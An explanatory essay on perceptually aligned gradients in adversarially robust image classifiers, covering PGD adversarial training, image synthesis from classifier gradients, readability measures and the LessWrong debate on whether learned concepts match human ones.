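# Perceptually aligned gradients as evidence that a model's concepts match human ones

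## Input gradients, adversarial attacks and the claim about concepts

Perceptually aligned gradients are a property of some image classifiers, the neural networks that sort pictures into classes such as "dog" or "truck". An input gradient shows which tiny changes to a picture's pixels would most alter the classifier's answer, and it can itself be displayed as a picture. For an ordinary classifier, this picture looks like static. Robust classifiers are trained to withstand deliberate, barely visible tampering, and in their gradients people often recognise the outline of the animal or features of the class towards which the changes would push the answer. Tsipras and colleagues reported the effect in 2019. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), a paper on generative models, cites them for the statement that the gradients of robust classifiers "align well with human perception", and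 proposes using such classifiers to steer pictures towards a chosen class.

Some researchers go further and suggest that if the changes that most affect a network's output are ones people find meaningful, the network may have learned the concepts that people have. Judging this inference requires some background on how the gradients arise and what "concept" could mean here.

### From the gradient to the attack

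A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers of the ImageNet photo collection, can be represented as a list of 150,528 numbers, each giving the strength of red, green or blue at one pixel. A classifier with parameters θ converts such a list x into a probability for each class. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how wrong the classifier's output is, given the correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. Training takes the derivative of the loss with respect to θ and adjusts θ to reduce the loss.

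The input gradient is the derivative of the same loss, or of the output for one class, with respect to x. It has one entry for each colour of each pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter in that colour. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that engineers can fit a network because it is differentiable, and that the same property lets an attacker work out how to spoil a picture.

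The attack needs only a small change because many tiny effects on the loss add up. If g is the input gradient, a small change δ raises the loss by roughly the sum of δᵢgᵢ over all 150,528 entries. If no entry may move by more than ε, the most harmful change moves each one by the full ε, up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative, so that every term adds to the loss. In random noise of the same strength, most of the terms cancel. If the entries of g were all equal in size, the most harmful change would raise the loss about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as much as typical random noise. A classifier can therefore label a visibly grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one altered by a pattern too faint to see.

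A picture altered in this way is an adversarial example. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which the network's most probable class for x + δ differs from the correct class of x, and the size of δ stays below a small radius ε. The small radius stands in for the requirement that people see no relevant difference, and Davis observes that no program can check that requirement itself. A search can find inputs with high loss, but only people can judge whether those inputs still look normal.

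The threat model is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) calls it the attack model and writes it as a set S of allowed perturbations, chosen to approximate perceptual similarity. The most common choice limits the change to each pixel value, to 4/255 of the full range for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. Another limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet picture by 4/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 6, while Davis puts the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures at about 130.

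Using any threat model means assuming that every picture in the set deserves the same label as the original. Hardly anyone would dispute this for a change of 4/255, but the assumption must eventually fail for larger sets, because a large enough change can turn any picture into any other.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the examples as they come. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, puts an attacker inside the average:

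min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change to a picture x, with label y, that makes the loss as large as possible. E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer part is the problem of finding parameters that make the average small. If the average were nearly zero, no attack within S would succeed, whatever method the attacker used.

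Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ]

The attack starts at a random point near the original picture. It computes the input gradient there, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by a step α in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the allowed set, the projection Π returns it to the nearest allowed picture. Under a per-pixel bound, this means clipping the values that have moved too far. After several rounds, the training procedure updates θ on the final picture with its original label, as it would on any other example. It then computes new attacks for the next batch of pictures against the updated network.

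A climbing method of this kind might miss the worst case. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five test pictures per model and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that other attacks that use only gradients would do little better. Their best network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46%. Robust networks also needed much more capacity than ordinary ones, because a boundary that stays outside a neighbourhood around every example has to be more complicated than one that only separates the examples.

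A network's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures it still labels correctly under attack. Salvatore and colleagues note that the measured figure is an upper limit, because testers can only try the attacks they know. The standard set of attacks is called AutoAttack. Robustness has improved since 2017 but is still incomplete. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) worked with four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers. The best of them, Swin-L, correctly labelled 79.7% of a sample of unaltered pictures and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

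Adversarial training therefore acts directly on the input gradient, which people later find meaningful. Each update uses pictures altered along this gradient and penalises the network for responding to the alteration, so the gradient is bound to change. It is not obvious from the formula why the gradient should come to look like a dog. The only human judgements in the procedure are the original labels and the choice of S.

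### What sharing a concept could mean

"Concept" is the least precise term in the argument. Experimenters have used it for at least three measurable things, and a model can match people on one but not another.

In one sense, a model and a person share the concept "cat" if they draw the category's boundary in the same place, so that they accept and reject the same pictures, including pictures that nobody would ever take. Reznik and colleagues use this standard when they build images on which two robust models confidently disagree and ask people to decide between them. Salvatore and colleagues use a similar standard. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs to which it assigns that class with a probability above a threshold, usually 0.9, and compare that set with the pictures people would accept.

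Another is invariance, meaning which changes to an input don't alter the answer. People still call an animal a cat when the light fades or the camera moves. Robust accuracy measures only a narrow part of this, invariance to the tiny changes the threat model allows. A model can also fail in the opposite direction, by giving the same answer after a change that would lead people to give a different one.

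The remaining sense is similarity. Most people would judge a wolf more similar to a husky than to a fire engine, and researchers can compare such judgements with distances between a network's internal responses.

A model's answers to every possible picture would determine its boundaries and its invariances, meaning the changes that leave the answer the same. They would not determine which things the model represents as similar, because two networks could give identical labels while one represented wolves as close to huskies and the other represented them as close to snowploughs. An input gradient contains far less information than the full set of answers, since it gives only the direction in which the output changes fastest at a single picture. A readable gradient is therefore local evidence about invariance, weaker evidence about where the boundaries are, and almost no evidence about similarity.

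### The inference, link by link

The argument from gradients to concepts has four steps. First, robust training gives readable gradients. Second, readable gradients show that the model uses features that people use. Third, a model that uses those features shares the human concept. Fourth, what holds for image classifiers would also hold for language models.

The claim that robust training gives readable gradients rests on observation, and robust models with meaningless gradients would count against it. If models that remain easy to fool also had readable gradients, robust training might still produce the effect, but readability would no longer be a sign of robustness. Researchers would then have to look for a common cause, such as a gradient that points towards more typical pictures.

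There is a technical objection to inferring which features a model uses from its readable gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier at will without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the picture to the raw score of every class changes the gradient of each score, but the addition cancels when the network converts scores to probabilities, so every answer stays the same. The paper replies that adversarial training removes this freedom, because the attack inside the training loss depends on the gradient. This is a good reply for the gradient of the loss, but it does not cover the gradient of a raw score, since the same addition would leave a robust classifier exactly as robust as before. Evidence that people ignore the features shown in the gradients,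 or that the gradients mostly reflect the statistics of the training pictures, would also invalidate the inference.

The favourable experiments suggest that models and humans share features, but they are not enough to establish a shared concept. Reznik and colleagues note that images optimised on adversarially trained networks shift both people's judgements and responses in the visual cortex of monkeys, but add that partial correspondence between two systems is enough to produce such transfer. Two people may both look at ears and whiskers and still disagree about what counts as a cat. Finding many pictures that people classify consistently but robust models classify differently would show that shared features don't guarantee a shared concept. Reznik and colleagues report that they made about a thousand candidate pictures and found many of this kind.

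The claim is hard to define for language models because a pixel can change by 4/255, but a word cannot change by a similarly small amount. Even adding a single word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. If automatically optimised prompts stayed just as unreadable as the target model became more robust, the claim would not extend to text, even if it held for images.

### Why alignment researchers care

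AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Davis connects this problem to adversarial examples by arguing that when engineers believe they have trained a network to recognise birds, it may really have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes many obvious non-birds. The difference rarely shows on natural photographs, but it would show if someone searched a huge space for whatever the learned function scores highest. A powerful AI system guided by a learned idea of "good outcome" would be doing that kind of search.

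Davis uses an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues to show how a boundary can be wrong yet almost never cause an error. A network learned to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no mistakes in ten million trials. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid, and most of its axes were the wrong length. It cut inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one, so the network would misclassify some points on the spheres.

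The word "squiggles" comes from a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two of the field's early theorists, about Christiano's plan for alignment. According to LessWrong's topic page on *Iterated Amplification*, the plan starts with weak aligned systems and uses each one to build a slightly smarter one that is still aligned. Yudkowsky, whom Davis quotes at length, expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in any function it learned, meaning special inputs that look typical of the training data but don't get the intended label. "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", he wrote, at least not with any amount that the physical universe could supply.

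Christiano answered that adversarial examples probably arise because networks lack capacity. The smallest network that classifies every perturbed picture correctly is larger than the smallest one that gets most pictures right, and adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data. He also doubted that alignment needed an exact match to human boundaries. A system that kept a wide margin around irreversible harm would be good enough, even if its other boundaries were odd. This second reply lowers the standard that a shared concept would have to meet.

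The evidence since then supports Christiano on the direction of the trend but doesn't settle where it ends. Mądry and colleagues had already found that greater capacity helps robustness. Of the four classifiers in the study by Reznik and colleagues, the smallest, with 44.5 million parameters, reached 42.2% robust accuracy, and the two largest, with nearly 200 million each, reached 60.1% and 62.3%. Their designs and training recipes also differed, however. For text, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) reports that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. Larger models need fewer examples to benefit from adversarial training, but more computation for the same gain.

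Davis argues that results from robust image models weaken Yudkowsky's worry. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust digit classifier under a Euclidean bound, its accuracy held up until the attack was allowed quite large changes, such as deleting part of a 9's loop to make a 4 or a 7. Davis gives more weight to experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in which images made to fool robust models also changed what people reported seeing. He concludes that ironing out the squiggles may be feasible, and he calls the evidence a clue. He also notes that some of the altered digits still contain meaningless pixel patterns, and that attacks using second derivatives or no gradients may still succeed.

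Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-standing contributor to the forum, raised the most substantial objection in a comment on Davis's essay. He suspected that adversarial training was "merely patching symptoms" by teaching a network to give less weight to particular features without fixing the underlying fault. He also asked how anyone could apply it to the case that worries alignment researchers. Adversarial training requires a threat model, and an AI system that optimises the whole world is not limited to changes of 4/255. It also requires correct labels. With pictures, one assumes that everything close to a labelled example has the same label, but no known measure of distance justifies that assumption when the label is how good a situation is. Asking people to judge each case would be slow, and people may have adversarial examples of their own, as Dai took the Gaziv experiments to suggest.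 The objection about threat models and labels is harder to answer than his first point, because it would apply even if image classifiers became perfectly robust.

Another commenter questioned whether there are boundaries to learn, arguing that whether a business plan will turn a profit can depend on tiny details in such a complicated way that no robust classifier is possible. Someone replied in the same thread that a boundary does not have to be smooth to be learnable, and blamed the tools.

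Stanislav Fort, a researcher on adversarial robustness, made the connection to alignment more directly in an August 2024 essay. People cannot write down the function their visual system computes, so they teach it to machines through labelled examples. The machine's version matches theirs on average but fails on inputs that are extremely rare among random ones and yet exist near every picture. People cannot write down their values either, and Fort expects the same kind of failure there. He argues that vision, which is easier and has clear benchmarks, has to be solved on the way to the harder problem. He is less impressed by adversarial training than Davis is, and describes it as fixing errors one at a time when there are too many to fix them all. In their 2026 paper, Salvatore and colleagues, including Fort, call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem of misalignment" and report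 that even the most robust networks they measured remain far from human perception.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, offers a more hopeful view, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of the information in one part of the world that matters far away from it. He proposes that most human concepts are such summaries and that a wide range of minds and machines will arrive at roughly the same ones. If he is right, a network's agreement with people about what makes a dog is not a coincidence, and readable gradients might be one sign of that agreement. Ordinary classifiers are awkward for the hypothesis because they learn from the same pictures as networks with readable gradients and classify them well, yet their gradients look like noise. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) objected more broadly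 that languages, cultures and academic fields settle on different abstractions, even though people's brains are nearly identical.

Almost all of this evidence comes from images. One reader of Beth Barnes's December 2021 post on the uses of adversarial training commented that features in robust vision networks tend to be easier to interpret, and wondered whether language models would show anything similar. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), an early experiment on text, trained a language model to flag story continuations in which a character gets hurt, then trained it further on attacks it had missed. The model became more robust to attacks like those in its training, though some still succeeded, and the remaining failures were less egregious. The experiment did not examine gradients, but it suggests that adversarial training can move a text classifier's remaining mistakes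 closer to the cases a person might find doubtful.

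## What gradients and attack images look like in robust vision models

Researchers use the name "perceptually aligned gradients" for three separate observations. First, the gradient of a robust classifier tends to trace the object in the photograph. Second, if you follow a robust classifier's gradient towards a chosen class for many steps, as an attack does, the picture gradually takes on features of that class. Third, the mean of the gradients at many noisy copies of a photograph often looks clearer than the gradient at the photograph itself, even in a network without robust training.

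A single gradient describes the classifier at one photograph. A synthesised image is the product of dozens or thousands of gradients, most of them taken at pictures that no camera produced, so it is evidence about a much larger region. An averaged gradient does not, strictly speaking, belong to the network at all. The average of several gradients is the gradient of the average:

(1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x + nᵢ) = ∇ [ (1/N) Σᵢ f(x + nᵢ) ]

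Here f is the network's score for a class and the nᵢ are samples of random noise. The clearer picture therefore reflects the network's average score over noisy copies of x, which can vary smoothly even where f does not.

### Attacks large enough to change the class

In the earliest of these experiments, Mądry and colleagues attacked their digit classifier with changes limited by Euclidean length, which could erase part of a 9's loop. They had trained the network against changes of up to 0.3 of the full range at each pixel, and its accuracy was still good at a Euclidean length of 4.5. A length of 4 is enough to turn sixteen pixels from black to white. They wrote that changes of that size would make people misclassify the digits too, but they did not test this on people.

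The researchers found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the network's first layer had any effect, each through a single non-zero weight. These filters set faint pixels to zero and pass bright ones on, which removes small changes without using any information about digit shapes. Thresholding doesn't fully explain the network's robustness, because networks the researchers built by hand with the same features failed on every test image under attack.

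*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) gave a much less favourable assessment of this network. It argued that the network did little better than one that first converts each picture to pure black and white, that it gave confident labels to unrecognisable images, and that its adversarial examples made little sense to people. It also found the network highly vulnerable to changes limited by Euclidean length. The papers probably disagree on this last point because they used different attacks. A thresholding filter has a gradient of zero below its threshold, so a search that follows gradients can stall close to an adversarial example that other searches would find. The later paper used both kinds of search. MNIST is therefore weak evidence for the claim about readable attacks, and most of the support has to come from photographs.

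In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST digits and on photographs from CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. Restricted ImageNet merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad groups such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". They displayed the gradients with no processing except clipping extreme values and rescaling. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other visible features of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no pattern that people could see.

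They then ran attacks far beyond the training limit. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 1 and attacked with lengths up to 40. On CIFAR-10, the limits were 0.314 in training and 4.7 in the attack. Attacks on ordinary networks produced grainy versions of the original photographs. Attacks on robust networks often produced images that could pass for another class, and blending the original with the attacked version gave a smooth and plausible transition.

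Some defences only appear to work because they make the gradient useless to an attacker. This result made that explanation less likely here, because following the gradient eventually changed the class in a meaningful way. Tsipras and colleagues called the experiments "only exploratory" and pointed to precursors. In 2015, Ian Goodfellow had observed that attacks on radial basis function networks, a type of simple digit classifier, resembled the target digit even though the classifier had only ordinary training. Ross and Doshi-Velez had obtained more readable gradients by penalising the gradient during training, so the effect did not depend on one particular method of making models robust.

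### Making a picture with one classifier

*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) uses large attacks to generate images. Suppose we want a picture of a house finch, one of ImageNet's thousand classes. The classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, trained to resist image changes of Euclidean length up to 3, which is about 2/255 per pixel value if spread evenly.

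Each run starts from a new picture, because following the gradient from the same start always leads to the same result. To make one, the program shrinks the training photographs of house finches to a quarter of their width and height. It computes the average value of each pixel and how the pixels vary together, then draws a random picture from a distribution with those statistics. When enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, the picture is a blur with roughly the colours and layout of a finch photograph.

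The program then applies projected gradient descent to the seed, this time to lower the loss for the label "house finch". It takes 60 steps, each of which moves the picture a distance of 1, and the projection keeps the picture within 40 of the seed. That limit is about thirteen times the one used in training, but less than a third of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. The program never compares its picture with a real finch. The seed contributes the palette and rough composition, but all the detail added during the run comes from the classifier's gradients.

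With small changes to the objective, the same procedure filled in missing patches, sharpened low-resolution pictures and made rough sketches of animals look more like photographs. The classifier used to generate the ImageNet pictures was only 45% accurate, so a network can contain enough information to generate recognisable pictures of a class even when it often mislabels test pictures.

On ImageNet, the robust classifier's pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, then a leading image generator, on one automatic measure of quality and far worse on another. The Inception Score, which rewards sets of images that a separate classifier labels confidently and assigns to many different classes, was 259 for the robust classifier, 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of a network's internal responses to generated and real pictures,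 and lower is better. It was 36.0 for the robust classifier and 7.4 for BigGAN. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly explain the high Inception Score by noting that their pictures are adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so a score based on another network's confidence will be too high. Other automatic scores for such images call for the same caution.

They also trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras, limiting the change to each pixel rather than the Euclidean length of the whole change, and then tried to turn zebras into horses. The results were not plausible, apparently because the network associated "horse" with blue sky. A person could recognise blue sky in that gradient, but it is not part of what anyone means by a horse. This failure matters more for the question of concepts than most of their successes, because it shows that a model's features can be readable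 without matching the human concept.

### Working backwards from a representation

A class score is a coarse target. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, aimed at the whole representation, the list of numbers in a network's second-to-last layer from which it computes its scores. They took two photographs, x₁ and x₂, and changed x₁ until its representation R came as close as possible to that of x₂:

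minimise over δ: ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

In an ordinary ResNet-50, this was easy, and the altered picture still looked like x₁ even though the network represented it almost exactly as it represented x₂. In a ResNet-50 trained on Restricted ImageNet against changes of length 3, the altered picture came to look like x₂ from many starting points, including pure noise. The optimisation ran for 10,000 steps with practically no limit on distance. When the experimenters limited the distance, they could get close to the robust network's representation of x₂ only by allowing changes much larger than those in training.

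The robust network labelled 92.4% of unaltered test pictures correctly and 81.9% under attacks of length 3, compared with 98.0% and 4.7% for the ordinary network. The inversions also worked for pictures from ImageNet classes the robust network had never trained on, so it had kept visual detail it did not need for its nine labels.

Engstrom and colleagues also altered pictures to maximise single numbers in the representation. In the robust network, maximising the same number tended to produce the same recognisable pattern from any starting picture, and the test photographs that most strongly activated that number showed the pattern too. This method could add stripes or red limbs to an animal. The robust network did not need the added rules favouring natural-looking images that earlier researchers had relied on to get presentable pictures from ordinary networks. Such rules make it hard to tell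 how much of a picture comes from the network.

They suggest that two pictures may have to look alike for a robust network to represent them alike. The experiment shows only that gradient descent, from the starting points they tried, arrived at pictures that resembled the target. There could be other pictures with the same representation that look nothing like the target and that this search did not find.

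### Robustness without an attacker

All the robust networks in these experiments on photographs came from adversarial training, so the readable images might have been a quirk of that procedure. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing. A smoothed classifier answers with the average output of a base network over copies of the picture with random noise added:

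f̂(x) = E[ f(x + n) ], with n drawn from a normal distribution of standard deviation σ

Averaging lets researchers prove that the model's prediction stays the same for every input within a certain distance of x, which nobody could do for large adversarially trained networks. The base network, a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, was trained on images with random noise added, without adversarial examples.

The experiment copied the earlier synthesis as closely as possible, with attacks of length 40 and σ = 0.5. Each step used the mean gradient over 20 random draws to approximate the average over all noise, which can't be computed exactly. The attacked pictures again resembled the target class, while the same attack on an ordinary network produced grainy noise. This is good evidence that adversarial training is not essential, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from training on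 noise and how much from averaging the gradients.

The pictures often lacked overall coherence. A synthesised solar dish, for example, consisted of several overlapping dishes. With noise at σ = 0.25, the attack scattered features of the class around the picture, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object. More noise also makes the classifier more robust and less accurate. How readable an attack looks also depends on how the experimenter runs it, since raising the average raw score gave more convincing pictures than lowering the usual loss.

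### How little robustness is enough

If readable pictures were a sign of robustness, weakly robust models should produce poor ones. In *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020) trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the size of the changes made to the training images. The table gives their accuracy.

| Largest change in training | Unaltered pictures | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
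|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained at 1/255 was as accurate on unaltered pictures as the ordinary network, and it had almost no robustness by the usual CIFAR-10 standard of 8/255. Yet its gradients already followed the object. Attacks of 32/255 on the adversarially trained networks turned cats into dogs, frogs into deer and trucks into cars.

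Readability does have some connection to robustness. The network trained at 1/255 still got about a third of pictures right under an attack of 4/255, where the ordinary network got almost none, and it was presumably more robust against changes as small as those in its training. The experiment shows that gradients become readable even when the changes used in training are small. A classifier with a readable gradient is therefore probably not an ordinary one, but the gradient doesn't show whether it would withstand a strong attack.

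More robustness can make a model less useful. Aggarwal and colleagues used several networks to draw a box around the bird in a photograph, and counted a box as correct if it overlapped well enough with one drawn by a person. The ordinary network succeeded on 60% of pictures, the one with the lightest robustness training on 78%, and the one with the heaviest on 70%. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) similarly found that gradients matched the score best at intermediate robustness. *MAGIC* (2022) applied the finding by synthesising images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, trained against small changes so that it stays accurate.

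There is also evidence that the link runs the other way, from readable gradients to robustness. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) trained classifiers to point their gradients in directions chosen in advance as meaningful, without using adversarial examples, and the resulting classifiers were more robust. Readable gradients and robustness therefore tend to occur together, but neither is a good measure of how much of the other a model has.

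### Whether gradients mark the pixels that matter

A gradient can look like a dog without showing what the classifier relies on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this by removing pixels. They ranked each picture's pixels by the size of the gradient and made two versions of the data set, one keeping only the top-ranked k% of each picture's pixels and the other only the bottom-ranked k%, with the rest set to zero. They trained a new network on each version and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. The difference is positive if large gradients mark informative pixels, and zero on average if the rankings are random. Retraining matters because a network that has only seen whole photographs may fail on masked ones simply because they look strange.

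For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For adversarially trained networks, the difference was positive at every k below 100%, and it grew with the size of the changes used in training. The results were the same for gradients of the raw score and of the loss, so they don't depend on the fact that raw-score gradients can be altered without changing any of the model's answers.

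A second experiment by Shah and colleagues helps explain why. It used pictures made of two blocks, stacked in random order. One block held a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the label, and the other held a fixed square pattern that carried no information. Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the square pattern almost never changed an answer, so both relied on the digit. But the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' highlighted only the digit.

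They propose that this happens because of "feature leakage", in which an ordinary network's gradient at one picture also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other pictures. When they fixed the digit at the top of every picture, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, as they would expect if leakage were the cause. They also proved that, for a simplified version of the task, at least one optimal ordinary network with a single very wide hidden layer shows leakage. Its gradient is equally large in every block where the deciding feature could occur and zero in the blocks where it never does.

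A messy gradient does not show that a network relies on features alien to humans, although people often infer this when comparing ordinary networks with robust ones. In the two-block pictures, both kinds of network based their answers on the same region, but only the robust networks had gradients that highlighted it in individual pictures. Robust training may change how faithfully gradients reflect the features a network uses, in addition to any change in the features themselves.

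### From captions to pictures

All the networks so far choose from a fixed list of labels. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) extended the work to CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images. One network converts an image to a list of numbers, the other does the same for a text, and training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. The gradient of this similarity shows which pixel changes would make an image better match a phrase such as "llama" or "Pikachu".

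In the original CLIP, these gradients looked meaningless and were full of square artefacts from the way the network cuts pictures into patches. Averaging over noisy copies removed the squares and made the gradients somewhat more readable, which shows the averaging effect in a network without robust training. Light adversarial training worked better. The authors left the text network unchanged and briefly retrained the image network against changes of Euclidean length 1.5, about 1/255 per pixel value. They kept the limit small because of the finding by Aggarwal and colleagues, and because heavier training might have damaged CLIP's general abilities.

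The retrained network could produce pictures from a caption without a separate image generator. The program starts from a blurry seed and changes the pixels to increase the similarity to the caption, averaging at each step over randomly cropped and altered copies. On 30,000 captions from the MS-COCO collection, the 150-million-parameter model had an Inception Score of 18.7, slightly above the 17.9 of the first DALL-E, a generator with 12 billion parameters. Its Fréchet distance was worse, at 42.3 against 27.5. Santurkar and colleagues had found the same pattern, with pictures scoring well on whether a network can recognize what they depict and less well on resemblance to real photographs.

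Drawings made with CLIPDraw also show how much averaging can do by itself. CLIPDraw adjusts a set of curves until CLIP scores the drawing as similar to a caption. Without averaging over altered copies, a separate network picked the right caption from a hundred for 1% of the drawings made with the original CLIP and 32% of those made with the retrained CLIP. With averaging, the figures were 70% and 72%, so on this measure averaging nearly eliminated the advantage from robust training. Ganz and Elad also report that the retrained model's drawings were preferred 78% of the time without averaging, but these preferences came from an automatic model trained on human ratings of other pictures.

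More recent image generators use robust classifiers as guides. A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier's gradient can push each step towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) trained a robust classifier that works at every noise level, and got better images than with an ordinary classifier. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) takes up the same idea. These results show that robust gradients are good directions for changing an image. The results are weaker evidence about what the classifier has learned, because the generator supplies most of the realism.

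### Ways of scoring readability

Most of the claims above rest on readers looking at the published pictures and agreeing that they look right. Several of the papers chose their examples at random, which guards against showing only the best, but inspection can still mislead in two ways. A gradient that traced every edge in a photograph would look readable but reveal nothing about the class. A convincing picture may also depend little on the network. Shah and colleagues recount tests in which several popular methods for explaining a network's answers gave much the same picture after experimenters randomised the network or its training labels. Plain input gradients passed those tests.

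Ratings by people who don't know which network produced a picture would be better. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, observed that a proper test would need human subjects and a formal definition of alignment with human vision. The founding experiments had neither, although later studies did show such images to people. But ratings only measure whether people recognise something in the picture, and people would also recognise the blue sky that one network had confused with horses.

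Pixel removal tests whether the highlighted areas carry information, without relying on human judgement. It doesn't test whether the pattern looks like anything. It also measures what a newly trained network can learn from the remaining pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the correct label. For example, removing the pixels highlighted by a dog-shaped gradient leaves a dog-shaped gap.

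The remaining option is to compare the gradient g with a reference direction r that the experimenter considers meaningful, such as the difference between the picture and a typical member of the target class. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, g·r / (‖g‖‖r‖), which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It is exact, takes little compute, and can be optimised directly during training. But the score depends entirely on the choice of r. There are many ways to make a cat look more like a dog, and a gradient containing a realistic muzzle a few pixels to the left of the one in r could score close to zero.

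The choice of measure affects whether more robust models seem to have more readable gradients. In the pixel-removal tests, stronger adversarial training always improved the result. Similarity to the score, however, rises and then falls as training gets stronger, and the most lightly trained of the robust networks did best in the bird-finding test. These results don't strictly conflict, because the experiments used different data and ranges of training, but anyone claiming that readability grows with robustness needs to say which measure they are using.

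## Why robustness moves gradients towards the data

A robust classifier's gradient traces features such as a dog's muzzle, which is puzzling. Every method of robust training teaches a classifier to respond little to small changes in a picture, and the standard methods do not single out any direction of change. One might therefore expect the gradient to be as noisy as usual, only fainter.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposed an explanation. Changing a photograph in almost any direction makes it less like anything a camera would produce. No training pictures lie in those directions, so sensitivity to them doesn't help a classifier, and robust training can remove it with little loss of accuracy. The remaining sensitivity is to the directions in which real pictures differ from one another, and people can recognise changes of that kind.

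### Directions on and off the data

Machine learning researchers commonly assume that natural pictures lie on a thin sheet, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values, much as the surface of a globe is a two-dimensional sheet in three-dimensional space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) give a rough idea of how few dimensions this sheet has in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, but 98 directions account for 90% of the variation among the pictures, and 216 account for 95%.

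The small changes to a picture x that keep it realistic, such as a slight turn of the head or a warmer light, form a flat space called the tangent space, which touches the manifold at x. Let P be the projection onto the tangent space and P⊥ the projection onto the directions perpendicular to it. Any change u is then the sum of an on-manifold part Pu and an off-manifold part P⊥u. The input gradient g of the output f for one class splits in the same way, into Pg and P⊥g.

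On-manifold gradient alignment means that the off-manifold share of the gradient is small:

‖g − Pg‖² / ‖g‖² ≤ ρ

The share is 0 if the gradient lies entirely in the tangent space and 1 if it is perpendicular to it. Off-manifold robustness is a statement about the output rather than the gradient. It compares the effect of the off-manifold part of some random noise u with the effect of the whole noise:

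E[(f(x + P⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²] ≤ ρ

This measure is relative, so a classifier can have a low ratio and still be easy to fool if the changes that fool it are mostly realistic.

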